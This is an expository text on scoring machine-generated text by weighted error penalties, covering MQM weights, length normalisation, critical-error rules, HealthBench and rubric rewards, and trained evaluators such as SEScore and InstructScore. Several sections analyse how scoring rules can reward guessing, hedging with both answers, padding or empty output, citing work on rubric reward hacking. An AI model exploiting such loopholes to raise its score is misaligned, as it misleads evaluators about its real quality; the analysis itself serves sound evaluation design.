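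Both linear models assume that the acceptable number of errors doubles when the length doubles. Lommel and colleagues quote a large buyer of translations whose evaluators disagreed with this assumption. They would fail a one-page sample for one major mistranslation and a seven-page sample for three or four, where a linear rule would allow seven.

Gladkoff, Han and Gasova (2025), in *Non-Linear Scoring Model for Translation Quality Evaluation*, asked quality managers at three large translation programmes to say, without calculating, how many minor errors they would accept in samples of one to 20 pages. At all three, the number rose more slowly as samples got longer, roughly as a logarithm of length. Linear scaling overestimated the acceptable number for long texts by up to 50%.

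The **non-linear model** therefore replaces the fixed rate with an acceptable total, *T*(*L*), that depends on length:

non-linear score = 100 − (100 − *M*) × *P* / *T*(*L*)

A simple curve with the right shape is *T*(*L*) = *a* ln(1 + *bL*). Suppose an evaluator accepts 10 points in 1,000 words but only 15 in 2,000. Then *a* ≈ 10.4 and *b* ≈ 0.0016. The evaluator would accept about 23 points in 5,000 words, where a linear rule of 10 points per 1,000 words would allow 50, and about 2.9 points in 200 words, where the linear rule would allow 2.

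The table shows scores for X and Y, calculated with weights of 1/5/25 and an acceptable total of 10 points in 1,000 words. The non-linear model also uses the curve above.

| Model | X | Y | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 83.5 | 91 | 99 |
| Calibrated linear | −65 | 10 | 90 |
| Non-linear | −13 | 38 | 90 |

Both summaries fail under every model, and Y always ranks first because they are the same length. The choice between a linear and a non-linear model matters only when texts differ in length.

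The evidence for the curve is limited. The managers imagined texts instead of reading them, and an instruction not to scale up from a known rate may have led them to give lower answers for long texts. Most of the questions concerned minor errors in translations. Managers may become less tolerant of spelling mistakes as a document gets longer, but that does not show whether the tenth wrong dose in a long medical report matters more or less than the first.

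### Why short samples give unstable scores

With weights of 1/5/25, one critical error adds 125 points per 1,000 words to a 200-word sample, but only about 7 to one of 3,400 words. Lommel and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that scores are reasonably stable only for samples of more than 200 sentences, or about 3,400 words. They consider samples below about 250 words too short for this kind of scoring, unless the sample is the whole text.

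X is a whole text, so its score describes X itself but is weak evidence about the model that wrote it. Suppose a model makes one critical error per 2,000 words on average, and that errors occur independently. About 90% of its 200-word summaries will contain no critical error, and the rest will each receive at least 125 points per 1,000 words for critical errors. No single summary can show the long-run average of 12.5. Even a set of 20 summaries has a 14% chance of containing no critical error. Real errors tend to cluster, as Lommel and colleagues note, which makes small samples even less reliable.

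Freitag and colleagues estimated how many rated segments (mostly single sentences) an evaluator needs to rank translation systems reliably, which they defined as a Kendall's tau of 0.9 with the ranking from their full data. They estimated 951 segments per system for English to German and 3,720 for Chinese to English. With the total fixed at 900 segments, taking three consecutive sentences from each of many documents gave a more accurate ranking than taking longer passages from fewer documents. Comparing systems on the same passages also helped.

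It also helps to have the same person rate the outputs being compared. In the Chinese–English data, the average penalty per segment ranged from 3.50 for the most lenient of six professional raters to 6.27 for the strictest, a wider range than the 3.43 to 5.85 across the ten sets of translations. The raters had different documents, which may explain some of their spread, but the choice of rater could clearly move a model up or down several places.

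### Where the weights come from

Many evaluators use conventional weights, but the conventions differ. Lommel and colleagues give MQM's default weights as 0/1/5/25, with 0 for neutral remarks. Qian, Orăsan and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation*, describe 1/5/10 as MQM's suggestion, and Freitag and colleagues report that the standard recommends 10 for a major error. *Specification-Aware Machine Translation and Evaluation for Purpose Alignment* (2025) assigns 100 points to a critical error.

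Borrowed weights make results easier to compare with earlier work, but using them assumes that the severity levels mean the same thing in both places, which is often untrue. For example, Freitag and colleagues dropped the critical level and gave a 25-point penalty to segments too garbled to annotate. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Translation Evaluators?* (2025) describes 25 points as the usual penalty for critical errors, such as untranslated text. In X, the same penalty would apply to a fluent sentence with one dangerous word. *The Devil is in the Errors* (2023) applies Freitag and colleagues' weights to errors found by a language model, which also assumes that the model grades severity as professional translators do.

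Another approach is to choose weights that give the most stable ranking of systems. Freitag and colleagues fixed the weight of a minor error at 1, tried weights from 1 to 10 for a major error, and repeatedly resampled their data to see how much the ranking changed. They chose 5 as the best balance between a stable ranking and clear differences between systems.

A stable ranking is repeatable but not necessarily right. Ranking systems by the average length of their output, for example, would be very stable. Choosing weights for stability also favours low weights for rare, severe errors. If one critical error in a few hundred texts carries a large weight, the ranking depends on whether the sample includes that text. This dependence is a good reason to collect more texts, but not to treat the error as less serious.

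Qian and colleagues used resampling to choose among weights for critical errors. Their data were 5,538 Chinese social media posts, translated by Google Translate and annotated for damage to the emotion of the original. They drew two samples of 5,000, ranked the translations in each by score, and calculated the correlation between the rankings. They repeated this 1,000 times and averaged the results.

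| Weights | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| 1/5/10 | 0.27 |
| 1/3/9 | 0.05 |
| 1/5/15 | 0.05 |
| 1/5/25 | 0.05 |

The paper adopted weights of 1/5/10, but the result only weakly supports them. All four correlations are low, and the gap between the first row and the others is hard to explain. Changing the critical weight from 10 to 15 would leave most translations in almost the same order, so it should barely affect stability. A rank correlation also requires matching the translations in one random sample with those in the other, and the paper doesn't explain how this was done.

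A third method is to **fit the weights to overall ratings**. For *Error Span Annotation*, annotators marked minor and major errors in German translations and then rated each segment from 0 to 100. The researchers tried different weights for major errors and found that the weighted sum correlated best with the rating at a weight of 4.8, close to the conventional 5.

This assumes that an overall rating reflects what the evaluator wants to measure. The 4.8 describes how strongly errors influenced bilingual readers and translators, on segments that averaged only about 0.5 to 1 marked errors. Those segments had no critical level, so the result doesn't show whether a critical error should deduct 10 points or 25. A clinician rating a whole summary for safety might produce very different weights from a reader rating it for fluency.

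The same ratings are a reason to doubt that error counts should be divided by length. A segment's rating had a correlation of −0.52 with its number of major errors, but only −0.37 with the number per unit of length. Readers seem to have responded more to the number of errors than to their density, at least in short passages.

Organizations with a record of past decisions can **fit the weights to those decisions** instead. Lommel and colleagues quote one whose evaluators had marked errors but judged acceptability separately. As a result, some translations failed with two or three errors and others passed with 20. The organization worked out how many errors typically led to rejection, compared several sets of weights and thresholds with that number, and tested its choice on new translations. Evaluators then reported any score that contradicted their judgement. This method assumes that the earlier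 decisions were sound.

None of these methods measures the consequences of errors. A team that wants a score to reflect harm has to ask experts directly how many major errors would be as bad as one critical error. If the experts answer that no number would be, a weighted sum is unsuitable.

### Whether five minor errors equal a major one

Any weighted sum sets how many less severe errors equal a more severe one. With weights of 1/5/25, five repeated sentences count as much as a missing allergy, and 25 count as much as a wrong dose.

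Such a rate is reasonable when the errors cause the same kind of loss. If the score estimates editing time, the minutes needed to fix each error can be added together. Deleting five repeated sentences may take longer than adding a missing allergy, so the right weights might even be close to 1/1/1. A rate can also make sense for readability, since many small distractions can make a reader give up or stop trusting the text.

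The exchange rate makes much less sense when the score represents harm. On the earlier scale for clinic summaries, minor errors mislead nobody about anything that matters, so no number of them should count as much as a missing allergy. Gladkoff and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem. They note that industry practice expresses any error as a number of minor ones, but they asked mainly about minor errors, partly because a few severe defects can decide the outcome regardless of the rest.

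If several minor errors together cause a serious misunderstanding, the annotator should record that misunderstanding as a major error, so that readers can see why the text lost points.

### Alternatives to a single sum

The simplest alternative is to **fail any text with a critical error**, whatever its score. Lommel and colleagues say that many quality systems do this. Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language*, tested the rule on 60 translations of the Greek physician Galen by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. Specialists marked the errors, which were weighted 1/5/25. At first, a translation passed if it scored at least 87 on MQM's raw scale. The researchers then also failed any translation with a critical error.

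| Work by Galen | Pass rate by score alone | Pass rate with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| *On Mixtures*, already translated into English | 96.7% | 86.7% |
| *On the Composition of Drugs*, never translated | 63.3% | 43.3% |

Nine of the 60 translations scored high enough to pass despite containing a critical error. The passages had about 215 Greek words, so a critical error lowered the score by roughly 12 points out of 100, and a translation with no other errors could still score about 88. By the same rule, a 200-word summary whose only error was the daily methotrexate dose would score 87.5 and pass.

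The average score also did not show how unevenly critical errors were spread. Without its three hardest passages, the drug book's average was only 2.1 points below that of the other work, but its pass rate under the critical-error rule was still 24.8 percentage points lower. Zainaldin and colleagues recommend the rule for readers who cannot check the Greek. They think the plain score may suit experts, who can find and correct an isolated error in an otherwise useful translation.

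When any critical error automatically fails a text, one grading mistake can fail it. Suppose a judge has a 2% chance of wrongly grading each minor or major error as critical. A text with ten such errors, like Y, would then have an 18% chance of failing by mistake. A second reader should therefore confirm every critical grade before the text fails.

A pass/fail rule can't rank texts that all pass or all fail. An evaluator who needs a ranking can **compare the worst errors first**. The text with fewer critical errors ranks higher, ties go to the text with fewer major errors, and minor errors settle any ties that remain. Y ranks above X because it has fewer critical errors. This method needs no weights, but unlike a plain count, it lets one critical error outweigh any number of lesser ones. A text with one critical error ranks below a text with 50 major errors and no critical ones. When two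 models rarely make critical errors, a single critical error can also decide which model ranks higher.

Another option is to **report a profile**, the number of errors at each severity. X has one critical, one major and three minor errors, while Y has no critical, two major and eight minor errors. A hospital might reject X for its critical error, while an editor with the record at hand might prefer X because it has fewer errors to fix. A profile supports both decisions, and anyone who needs a total can calculate it. Profiles are less convenient for choosing among dozens of models, so a published ranking should give the profile beside the score.

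Annotators can also **give an overall rating** after marking the errors, which avoids the need for a formula. In *Error Span Annotation*, these ratings agreed better with a separate, high-quality MQM evaluation than did weighted sums of the errors the same annotators marked. Kendall's tau was 0.23 for the ratings and 0.17 for the sums in one run, and 0.25 and 0.24 in another. However, nobody can recalculate a rating for a different use.

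Model judges can supply both an overall score and the list of errors needed to calculate a weighted penalty, but the two measures are not interchangeable. In *Text-Only vs. Image-Aware VLM Judges for Manga Translation Evaluation*, Kimura and Suzuki (2026) had three models list the errors on 180 comic pages and score each page out of 100. Across all their tests, the scores ranked pages in much the same order as penalties calculated with fixed weights (a rank correlation of 0.82). The sizes of the differences between pages matched less well (a linear correlation of 0.49).

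### How to check whether the weights matter

A sensitivity check shows whether a conclusion depends on the weights. It needs no new annotation if the evaluator has stored the number of errors at each severity level.

The first step is to rewrite the weighted sum using cumulative counts. Let *N*₁ be the number of errors at minor level or above, *N*₂ the number at major or above and *N*₃ the number of critical errors. If the three weights are *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃, then

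*P* = *w*₁*N*₁ + (*w*₂ − *w*₁)*N*₂ + (*w*₃ − *w*₂)*N*₃

If a more severe error is never weighted less than a milder one, none of the three multipliers is negative. For any such weights, a text that has no more errors than another on any of the three counts therefore cannot have a higher penalty.

X and Y do not pass this test. Their cumulative counts are 5, 2, 1 and 10, 2, 0, so X is better on the first and Y on the last. With *w*₁ set to 1, the difference between them is

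*P*(X) − *P*(Y) = *w*₃ − *w*₂ − 5

X is worse when a critical error counts for over five points more than a major one. The evaluator only has to defend a view on whether the gap is that large, not an exact set of weights. For a clinic summary, most clinicians would probably say that replacing a major error with a possibly fatal dose is much worse than adding five repeated sentences.

The next step is to vary the other choices that affect the total:

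- **Counting.** If the repeated dose counts twice, the difference becomes 2*w*₃ − *w*₂ − 5. With a major weight of 5, X is then worse whenever a critical error costs more than 5 points.
- **Severity grades.** If a second annotator regraded the missing allergy as critical, X's total under 1/5/25 would rise from 33 to 53. If the annotator regraded the dose as major, it would fall to 13 and X would win.
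- **Length.** Kimura and Suzuki compared judges that saw only the text with judges that also saw the page images. They divided the penalties by words, by speech bubbles, by characters in the original and by words again after excluding short pages. The judges with images reported lower penalties every time.

Kimura and Suzuki kept the weights at 0/1/5 for neutral, minor and major errors. Their published counts show that adding images would also have lowered the weighted error total with other weights for minor and major errors, as long as major errors weighed at least as much as minor ones. With images, one of the three models, Qwen3-VL, reported 66 fewer major errors but 27 more minor ones, so its count fell from 212 to 146 for major errors and from 560 to 521 for minor and major errors combined. The other two models reported fewer errors at both levels.

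The last step is to resample the texts and repeat the comparison, because a result can hold under every set of weights and still depend on a few unusual texts. The evaluator draws a new set of source documents at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the two models' scores on that set. After 1,000 repetitions, the evaluator can report how often each model scored better under each set of weights.

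The useful result of ranking many systems is a list of which comparisons hold when the severity weights change and which do not. In Freitag and colleagues' English–German data, all three human translations had lower penalties than every machine translation for both major and minor errors, so no choice of positive weights could put a machine first. The order of two machine systems, eTranslation and Tencent, depends more on the weights. eTranslation's average penalty was 2.33 and Tencent's was 2.35, but eTranslation had slightly more points for major errors (1.18 against 1.15) and fewer for minor ones (1.16 against 1.22). If all penalties for major errors doubled, the two would be roughly level, so an evaluator should report them as tied.

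## Subtracting for errors or crediting strengths

A penalty total measures only what is wrong with a text, so a blank page gets a perfect score unless the annotator records omissions. With weights of 1/5/25, summary X has 33 penalty points and a blank page has none. Penalizing omissions corrects this. If a doctor needs ten facts from the record and each missing fact adds 5 penalty points, the blank page has 50 points and ranks below X.

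A score that only gives credit has the opposite fault. If X contains eight of the ten facts, it earns eight points even if it also gives a dangerous dose and any number of invented facts. A model uncertain about the dose could state both "daily" and "weekly" to guarantee the credit.

Some rubrics (lists of weighted criteria for checking an answer) have one part that only subtracts. *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026) describes a seven-part rubric whose medical safety part covers only harm in what the answer states. An empty answer contains no harmful statements, so the other parts have to account for what is missing. This works as long as readers consider the safety score together with the other scores.

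### When stating a claim pays

Suppose a claim has a probability *p* of being wrong. It earns credit *c* if it is right and costs *e* if it is wrong, and leaving it out costs *o*. The expected score for stating the claim is (1 − *p*)*c* − *pe*, and the score for leaving it out is −*o*. Stating it pays when

(1 − *p*)*c* − *pe* > −*o*

which rearranges to

*p* < (*c* + *o*) / (*c* + *e*)

The right-hand side is the break-even point, the highest error probability at which the claim is still worth stating.

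| Scoring rule | *c* | *o* | *e* | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract for errors only | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Subtract for errors and, less heavily, for omissions | 0 | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Subtract equally for errors and omissions | 0 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Give credit only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Under the first rule, making a claim is never better than saying nothing, because even a claim that is certain to be right scores the same as silence. Under the second, a claim is worth making if it is more than 80% likely to be right. Under the last, any claim with some chance of being right is worth making.

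The third row shows that a score based only on deductions can also encourage guessing. If annotators grade both a wrong dose and a missing dose as critical, a wrong guess loses no more points than leaving the dose out. If a wrong dose loses 25 points and a missing one loses 5, guessing breaks even when the chance of being wrong is 0.2. A hospital that wanted a model to be 99% sure of a dose before stating it would have to deduct 100 times as many points for a wrong dose as for a missing one.

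*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) applies the same reasoning to short questions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*), so answering has a positive expected score only if the model's confidence exceeds *t*. The penalty is 9 points for a threshold of 90%. For 75%, the formula gives 3, although the paper lists 2. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examined graded answers as right or wrong and gave "I don't know" no credit, which makes guessing the best policy. The paper recommends stating the penalty in the question, as some school examinations do, to make the required confidence clear.

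Giving credit and subtracting points can also be equivalent. Charging 1 point for an omission and 5 for an error has the same break-even point as giving 1 point for a right claim and charging 4 for a wrong one. Every outcome scores one point higher under the second rule, so for a fixed list of required facts, both rules rank all texts in the same order. The only difference is which text scores 0, a perfect one under the first rule or an empty one under the second.

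The formula assumes that the judge catches every error and omission. Suppose instead that it catches a fraction *q* of omissions and a fraction *d* of errors, and treats the remaining errors as correct. The break-even point becomes (*c* + *qo*) / (*d*(*c* + *e*)). If a judge catches 90% of errors but only 25% of omissions, the second rule's break-even point falls from 0.2 to about 0.06. Omissions are much harder for model judges to detect than false statements, so a rule that looks balanced can still favour leaving claims out.

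### How HealthBench scores silence

HealthBench, which Arora, Wei and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2025, uses both credits and penalties. It contains 5,000 conversations about health, each with its own criteria written by physicians. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) sets out the scoring rule. Each criterion has between −10 and 10 points, and an answer that commits a fault meets the negative criterion for it. If *G* is the credit the answer earns, *B* the penalty points it incurs and *P* the total credit available, the score for one conversation is

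*H* = (*G* − *B*) / *P*

Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, give the example of a patient with haemophilia who is still bleeding into a joint after treatment and whose blood pressure is falling. The table shows the points for an answer by their company's medical assistant, DR. INFO, and for an empty answer.

| Criterion | Points available | DR. INFO | Empty answer |
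|---|---|---|---|
| Says to call for help within the first two sentences | +10 | 0 | 0 |
| Fails to direct the user to emergency help | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Mentions giving fluids | +7 | +7 | 0 |
| Gives a specific dose of clotting factor | +8 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | −3 | −10 |

Dividing by the 25 points of available credit gives −0.12 for DR. INFO and −0.40 for the empty answer. The empty answer scores below zero because the second criterion penalizes an omission. Many of the heaviest penalties seem to be for omissions. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, models incurred penalties of 8 to 10 points mostly on completeness criteria.

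If omissions carry no penalty, an empty answer scores 0. An answer also scores 0 if its points for useful advice equal its deductions for harmful advice, although the two answers would affect a patient very differently.

HealthBench scores can also depend on length. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives an adjusted score of *H* − *k*(*L* − 2000), where *H* is the unadjusted score, *L* is the answer's length in characters and *k* is a small constant. Penalising length is a sensible way to discourage padding. If stating a claim loses *l* points because of its length, the break-even point falls to (*c* + *o* − *l*) / (*c* + *e*), so some claims are not worth stating even under a rule that only gives credit. But the formula also rewards answers for being shorter than 2,000 characters. An empty answer gains about 0.06 with the constant for HealthBench Professional and about 0.16 with the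 one for HealthBench Hard. Penalising only the characters beyond 2,000 would avoid this.

### Where other schemes put zero

Developers who train models on rubrics often want a reward between 0 and 1. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a normalized version that gives credit for each listed fault the answer avoids. If *N* is the total of all available penalties, the reward is

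*R* = (*G* + *N* − *B*) / (*P* + *N*)

On a single prompt, this ranks answers exactly as HealthBench's rule does, because *R* = (*PH* + *N*) / (*P* + *N*), and the break-even point is the same. But an answer now gets a reward of 0 only if it earns no credit and commits every listed fault. One that earns no credit but commits none of the faults scores *N* / (*P* + *N*).

Mahmoud and colleagues scored the same HealthBench answers by Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, at 0.212 with the original rule and 0.474 with the normalized one. Those averages imply that penalties make up about a third of all points, so an answer that met no criteria, positive or negative, would score roughly 0.33 under the normalized rule. A reader who saw only the 0.474 could easily overestimate how much the model had contributed to it.

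Normalization doesn't fix weak penalties. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) instructs a model to write rubrics in which an essential item adds 5 points and a pitfall subtracts only 1 or 2. If a claim would add 5 points when right and subtract 2 when wrong, including it raises the expected score as long as its probability of being false is below 5/7, or about 71%.

*Judge Like Human Examiners* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) scores credit and penalties separately. Its method, WIMPE, splits a reference answer into points weighted 1, 2 or 3. An answer gets full, half or no credit for each point, and its coverage score is the weighted average. A second score gives the weighted share of points that the answer contradicts. An empty answer gets zero on both, which is the worst possible coverage score and the best possible contradiction score.

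Keeping the scores separate lets a reader distinguish an empty answer from one whose errors cancel its strengths. However, the coverage score does not measure only correct content, because many half-credit points involved wrong information. An invented statement about something outside the reference answer may not affect either score. If an evaluator subtracted the contradiction score from the coverage score, a wrong claim would lower the result as much as a right one would raise it, and the break-even accuracy would be 0.5.

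Coverage scores matched rankings of the answers more closely than contradiction scores did on seven of ten tasks. This is weak evidence that readers care more about coverage, because GPT-4o produced both the rankings and the scores. Replacing the importance weights with equal weights changed the coverage score's correlation with the rankings by no more than about 0.01 on the three tasks tested.

*Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores errors lower than omissions. A met criterion earns 1 point, a partly met one 0.5 and an omission 0, while an error subtracts 0.5. Answering therefore scores better on average than omitting whenever the answer has more than a one-third chance of being right. That threshold seems too low for cancer care, because a model can gain by stating a diagnosis or treatment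 that is more likely to be wrong than right.

Text simplification has a different natural zero. Heineman, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Dancing Between Success and Failure*, present SALSA, in which annotators mark every change a writer or model makes to a difficult sentence. Replacing an "exponentially decaying curve" with one that "gets smaller and smaller over time" is a good edit. Turning a record inflation rate for groceries into a record cost is a bad one. Annotators rate each good or bad edit from 1 to 3, and the score is

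*S* = Σ exp(*ℓ*ₑ) · *w*ₑ · *r*ₑ

Here *ℓ*ₑ is the edit's share of the combined length of both sentences, *w*ₑ is the weight for its type and *r*ₑ is its rating. In the word-level version, bad edits count as negative and good ones as positive, on a scale from −3 to 3. A model that copies the sentence unchanged scores 0, so a negative score means the reader would have been better off with the original. CRIMSON has a similar baseline, where a report describing a normal chest scores 0.

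| Scheme | What zero means | Can a single score be negative? |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | No points, or credit and penalties that cancel out | Yes |
| Normalized rubric reward | No credit and every listed fault | No |
| WIMPE coverage | No required point covered | No |
| WIMPE contradiction | No required point contradicted | No |
| Cancer-care rubric | No credit, or errors that cancel it out | No; the minimum is 0 |
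| SALSA | No edits, or good and bad edits that cancel out | Yes |

### Why negative scores are useful

As with the floor on a penalty scale, once a score reaches the minimum of 0, further errors don't lower it. The cancer-care rubric divides staging into four judgements, three on categories describing the tumour and its spread and one on the overall stage. If they count equally, a model with one right and three wrong scores −0.5, which the rubric raises to 0. A model with all four wrong also gets 0, as does one that declines to stage the cancer. Errors were the main kind of failure in staging, at 48.2%, so the minimum may have hidden many differences like these.

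The score also depends on whether the evaluator applies the limit before or after averaging. Suppose a model scores 0.6 on one conversation and −0.4 on another. The average is 0.1, but it rises to 0.3 if the evaluator first replaces −0.4 with 0. The HealthBench rule in *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* limits only the final average, and *InclusionMed* (2026) describes the same procedure for HealthBench Professional. Ravichandran and colleagues, however, print code that limits each answer's score. They report 0.68 for DR. INFO on HealthBench Hard, compared with a published 0.46 for GPT-5. If they used that code for DR. INFO and the published GPT-5 score followed the official rule, part of the gap comes from the difference in scoring.

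Al-Sumaidaee, Abdoli and colleagues (2026) allow negative scores in *Beyond Fluency* because they consider a wrong answer with added fabrications worse than an unhelpful one. They tested four models on 31 questions about Saudi dialect and culture, and every model had at least one negative score. GPT-5.6's lowest was −44.8%. Kimi K3 averaged 53.1% and GPT-5.6 averaged 52.6%, but raising negative scores to 0 would narrow that gap and might reverse it.

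Evaluators should keep negative scores for individual answers and limit only the published average, if they need a limit. They should also publish the score of an empty answer, or of an unchanged copy of the source text in simplification tasks, so that readers can see what a model scores for doing nothing.

### Errors nobody listed and strengths nobody required

The usual argument for subtracting is that people agree more easily on errors, at least factual ones, than on strengths such as insight. But agreement on errors is sometimes poor. In the SALSA annotations, kappa ranged from 0.51 for harmful deletions to 0.02 for badly restructured sentences, and was 0 for unclear references, which hardly ever occurred. Rare errors tend to produce low kappas, so these figures probably understate how well people recognized the errors.

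Errors are not generally easier to score automatically than strengths. Heineman and colleagues trained a metric on their annotations, and its scores correlated with human scores at 0.46 for good edits but only 0.17 for errors. They suggest that errors were too rare and varied for metrics to predict well.

A stronger argument for subtracting is that an annotator can find errors that nobody anticipated. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that a rubric writer can list the facts an answer should contain but not all the ways it might mislead. By their count, 76.1% of the weight in HealthBench is on presence criteria, which an answer satisfies by containing something, and 22.5% is on absence criteria, which it satisfies by avoiding a fault. An answer loses no points for an error that no criterion covers, so a claim that risks only such an error has a break-even point of at least 1 if it might earn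 credit.

Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues offer a partial solution. Native speakers wrote the criteria for a good answer before seeing any output, then penalised each error they found in the answers. Every model could earn the same credit, but the penalties could cover faults nobody had foreseen. The method's weakness is consistency between annotators. "Ambiguous framing", which the researchers consider the category most dependent on judgement, accounted for 37.3% of the 466 errors they recorded.

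The case for crediting strengths is that some of them have no matching error. Suppose a patient's record shows that mouth ulcers began a week after a change of dose. One summary points out the connection, and another reports both facts separately. The second contains no error, and few annotators would call the missing connection an omission, so subtracting points for errors would give both summaries the same score. It would also discourage pointing out such connections, because a wrong one would lose points and a correct one would gain none.

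Heineman and colleagues argue that error-only schemes favour generic writing for this reason, and their results show how much such schemes can miss. T5-3B, a cautious model that changed little, and GPT-3.5 without examples both had an average error score of 0.34, so an error-only scheme would have ranked them equally. But T5-3B's average score for good edits was 0.39, compared with 1.75 for GPT-3.5. Their overall averages are less useful because they are close to the sum of the good-edit and error scores, when errors should lower the total.

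Crediting strengths also has risks. In the cancer-care study, detailed prompts that listed what to cover improved the quality of decisions but made answers less faithful to the record and less safe. One likely reason is that the prompts led models to make more claims. A score that credited only the decisions would have shown the improvement but not the losses in faithfulness and safety.

For a text like X, a reasonable scheme is to subtract points for errors and for omissions from a list of required facts, then add a small credit for useful content beyond the list. A second reader should confirm that the extra content would benefit the intended reader, and a limit on the total credit would discourage padding. The break-even formula can set the size of the credit. If a wrong claim loses 5 points and the evaluator wants models to offer an insight only when it is at least 80% likely to be correct,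 the credit should be 1.25 points, because 1.25 / (1.25 + 5) is 0.2, the highest acceptable chance of error.

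## Training models to report errors and penalties

An automatic evaluator is a language model that reads a text, usually along with its source or a reference version, and produces the same kind of error list as a human annotator. Software then adds up the penalty points. Developers can prompt a large general-purpose model to do this, but a smaller model trained for the task costs less to run and lets them process patient records without sending the records to another company.

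The developer gives the model a text *y* with its reference or source *x*, and adjusts the model to reduce −log *P*(error list | *x*, *y*), which makes the correct list more probable. Getting enough correct lists is harder than the training itself because expert annotation is expensive, so most developers have planted errors in good text or used a stronger model to annotate faulty text.

### Planting errors and grading them by rule

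Xu, Tuan and colleagues (2022), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, trained an evaluator called SEScore without any human annotations. They made its training data as follows:

1. Take an ordinary sentence as the reference.
2. Insert, delete or replace a few words at random, or swap two words.
3. Use a second model to check whether the sentence before the change entails the sentence after it, and the reverse. If both probabilities are at least 0.9, the change costs 1 point. Otherwise it costs 5.
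4. Make up to five such changes, never to the same words twice, and add up the points.

SEScore learned to predict the total penalty from the reference and the altered sentence. It returns only that number, so a user can't see which errors it penalized.

The two-way rule detects whether the meaning changed but doesn't measure how much the change matters. Suppose someone planted the faults of summary X in a correct summary. The rule would deduct 5 points each for changing the weekly dose to a daily one, adding the harmless drive to the clinic, and deleting the penicillin allergy, since the shorter summary no longer entails the original. It would deduct 1 point each for the repeated sentence and the wordy phrase.

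Even these crude grades helped. When every error instead carried the same 1-point penalty, SEScore's Kendall's tau with human scores for individual Chinese–English translations from 2020 fell only from 0.26 to 0.23, but its correlation with human scores for whole translation systems fell from 0.68 to −0.06. This second drop was smaller in the other three tests, and there were few systems to compare, so its exact size means little. SEScore also disagreed with people more on long passages than on short ones.

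Random edits often produce sentences that no modern system would write. *SESCORE2* (Xu, Qian and colleagues, 2022) instead retrieves similar sentences from a large collection and borrows the differences between them, so "I like dogs" might become "I like cats". To grade a new word, it hides the word and uses a multilingual model to estimate how probable that word is, given the rest of the sentence and a translation. If the translation is the Chinese for "I like dogs", "cats" should be improbable and receive a 5-point penalty.

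SEScore2 subtracts 5 points for a deletion only if the missing word is distinctive, as measured by a statistical weight that is low for very common words. It would therefore probably subtract 1 point for deleting "not", although the deletion reverses the meaning. Across six tests on translation, data descriptions and dialogue, SEScore2 had an average tau of 0.28, compared with 0.25 for SEScore.

### Having a strong model write the error lists

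InstructScore (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) was an early evaluator that returned a full list of errors. The team gave GPT-4 a correct sentence and specified the number of errors to introduce, with the category and severity of each. GPT-4 then wrote a paraphrase to serve as the reference, a version with the specified errors, and the location and explanation of each error. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 10,000 such examples for each kind of task. Each minor error subtracted 1 point from the score, and each major error subtracted 5.

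GPT-4 did not always insert the type of error it was asked for. In one published example, it was asked for a grammar error but changed "overwhelming the reader" to "making the reader bored". The new wording is grammatical but has the wrong meaning, yet it is still labeled a grammar error in the training data.

The trained model's own lists had faults too, such as quoting words that appeared only in the reference or reporting one error twice. To reduce them, the team had the model write several lists for each real output, used GPT-4 to check every field, and trained the model further on the best lists. Human raters judged 77% of fields correct before this step and 88% after. The improvement did not change the model's correlation with human translation scores, which stayed at a tau of 0.40.

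InstructScore needs a reference, which long answers seldom have. *TIGERScore* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2023) needs only the instruction, the input and the output. GPT-4 annotated real outputs from more than 50 systems, along with faulty outputs it had written, and deducted between 0.5 and 5 points for each error. Automatic checks removed about 35% of these annotations, for example because the quoted location did not exist, and a review by GPT-4 removed about another 15%. The team trained Llama 2 models on the remaining 42,484.

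The larger TIGERScore model had a tau of 0.31 to 0.37 on summaries, translations, data descriptions and stories. Its tau on long answers was 0.33, but GPT-4 supplied both the ratings for that task and the training data, so this figure doesn't measure agreement with people.

### Open-weight judges and their explanations

The more recent *OPENLGAUGE* (Kartáč, Lango and Dušek, 2025) uses open-weight models instead of GPT-4. Five models each examine one quality of a text at a time, such as coherence, listing errors with a severity from 1 to 5 and then giving an overall rating. A sixth model merges the lists. The final score is the average of the five overall ratings, not a sum of severities. *OPENLGAUGE* also trains a smaller evaluator, Llama 3.1 8B, on about 38,000 outputs annotated by this ensemble.

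The ensemble had a tau of 0.58 with human judgements of the factual consistency of news summaries, and the small model had 0.55. GPT-4, prompted directly, had 0.53, TIGERScore 0.45 and InstructScore 0.06. InstructScore had not been trained on summaries, so a good result on translation did not predict a good result on this task.

Five experts then checked the reported errors in 40 basketball reports, a kind of text that none of the evaluator models had been trained on.

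| Evaluator | Errors reported | Marked a real error | Explanation correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpeNLGauge ensemble | 366 | 83% | 63% |
| OpeNLGauge small model | 308 | 72% | 39% |
| TIGERScore | 65 | 32% | 38% |

TIGERScore's 32% is low mostly because it gave no location for 42 of the 65 errors it reported. It marked correct text as wrong only twice. The check also did not count missed errors. The ensemble marked about eight real errors per report, while Thomson and Reiter's annotators found about 20 in reports of the same kind, so the ensemble may have missed more than half.

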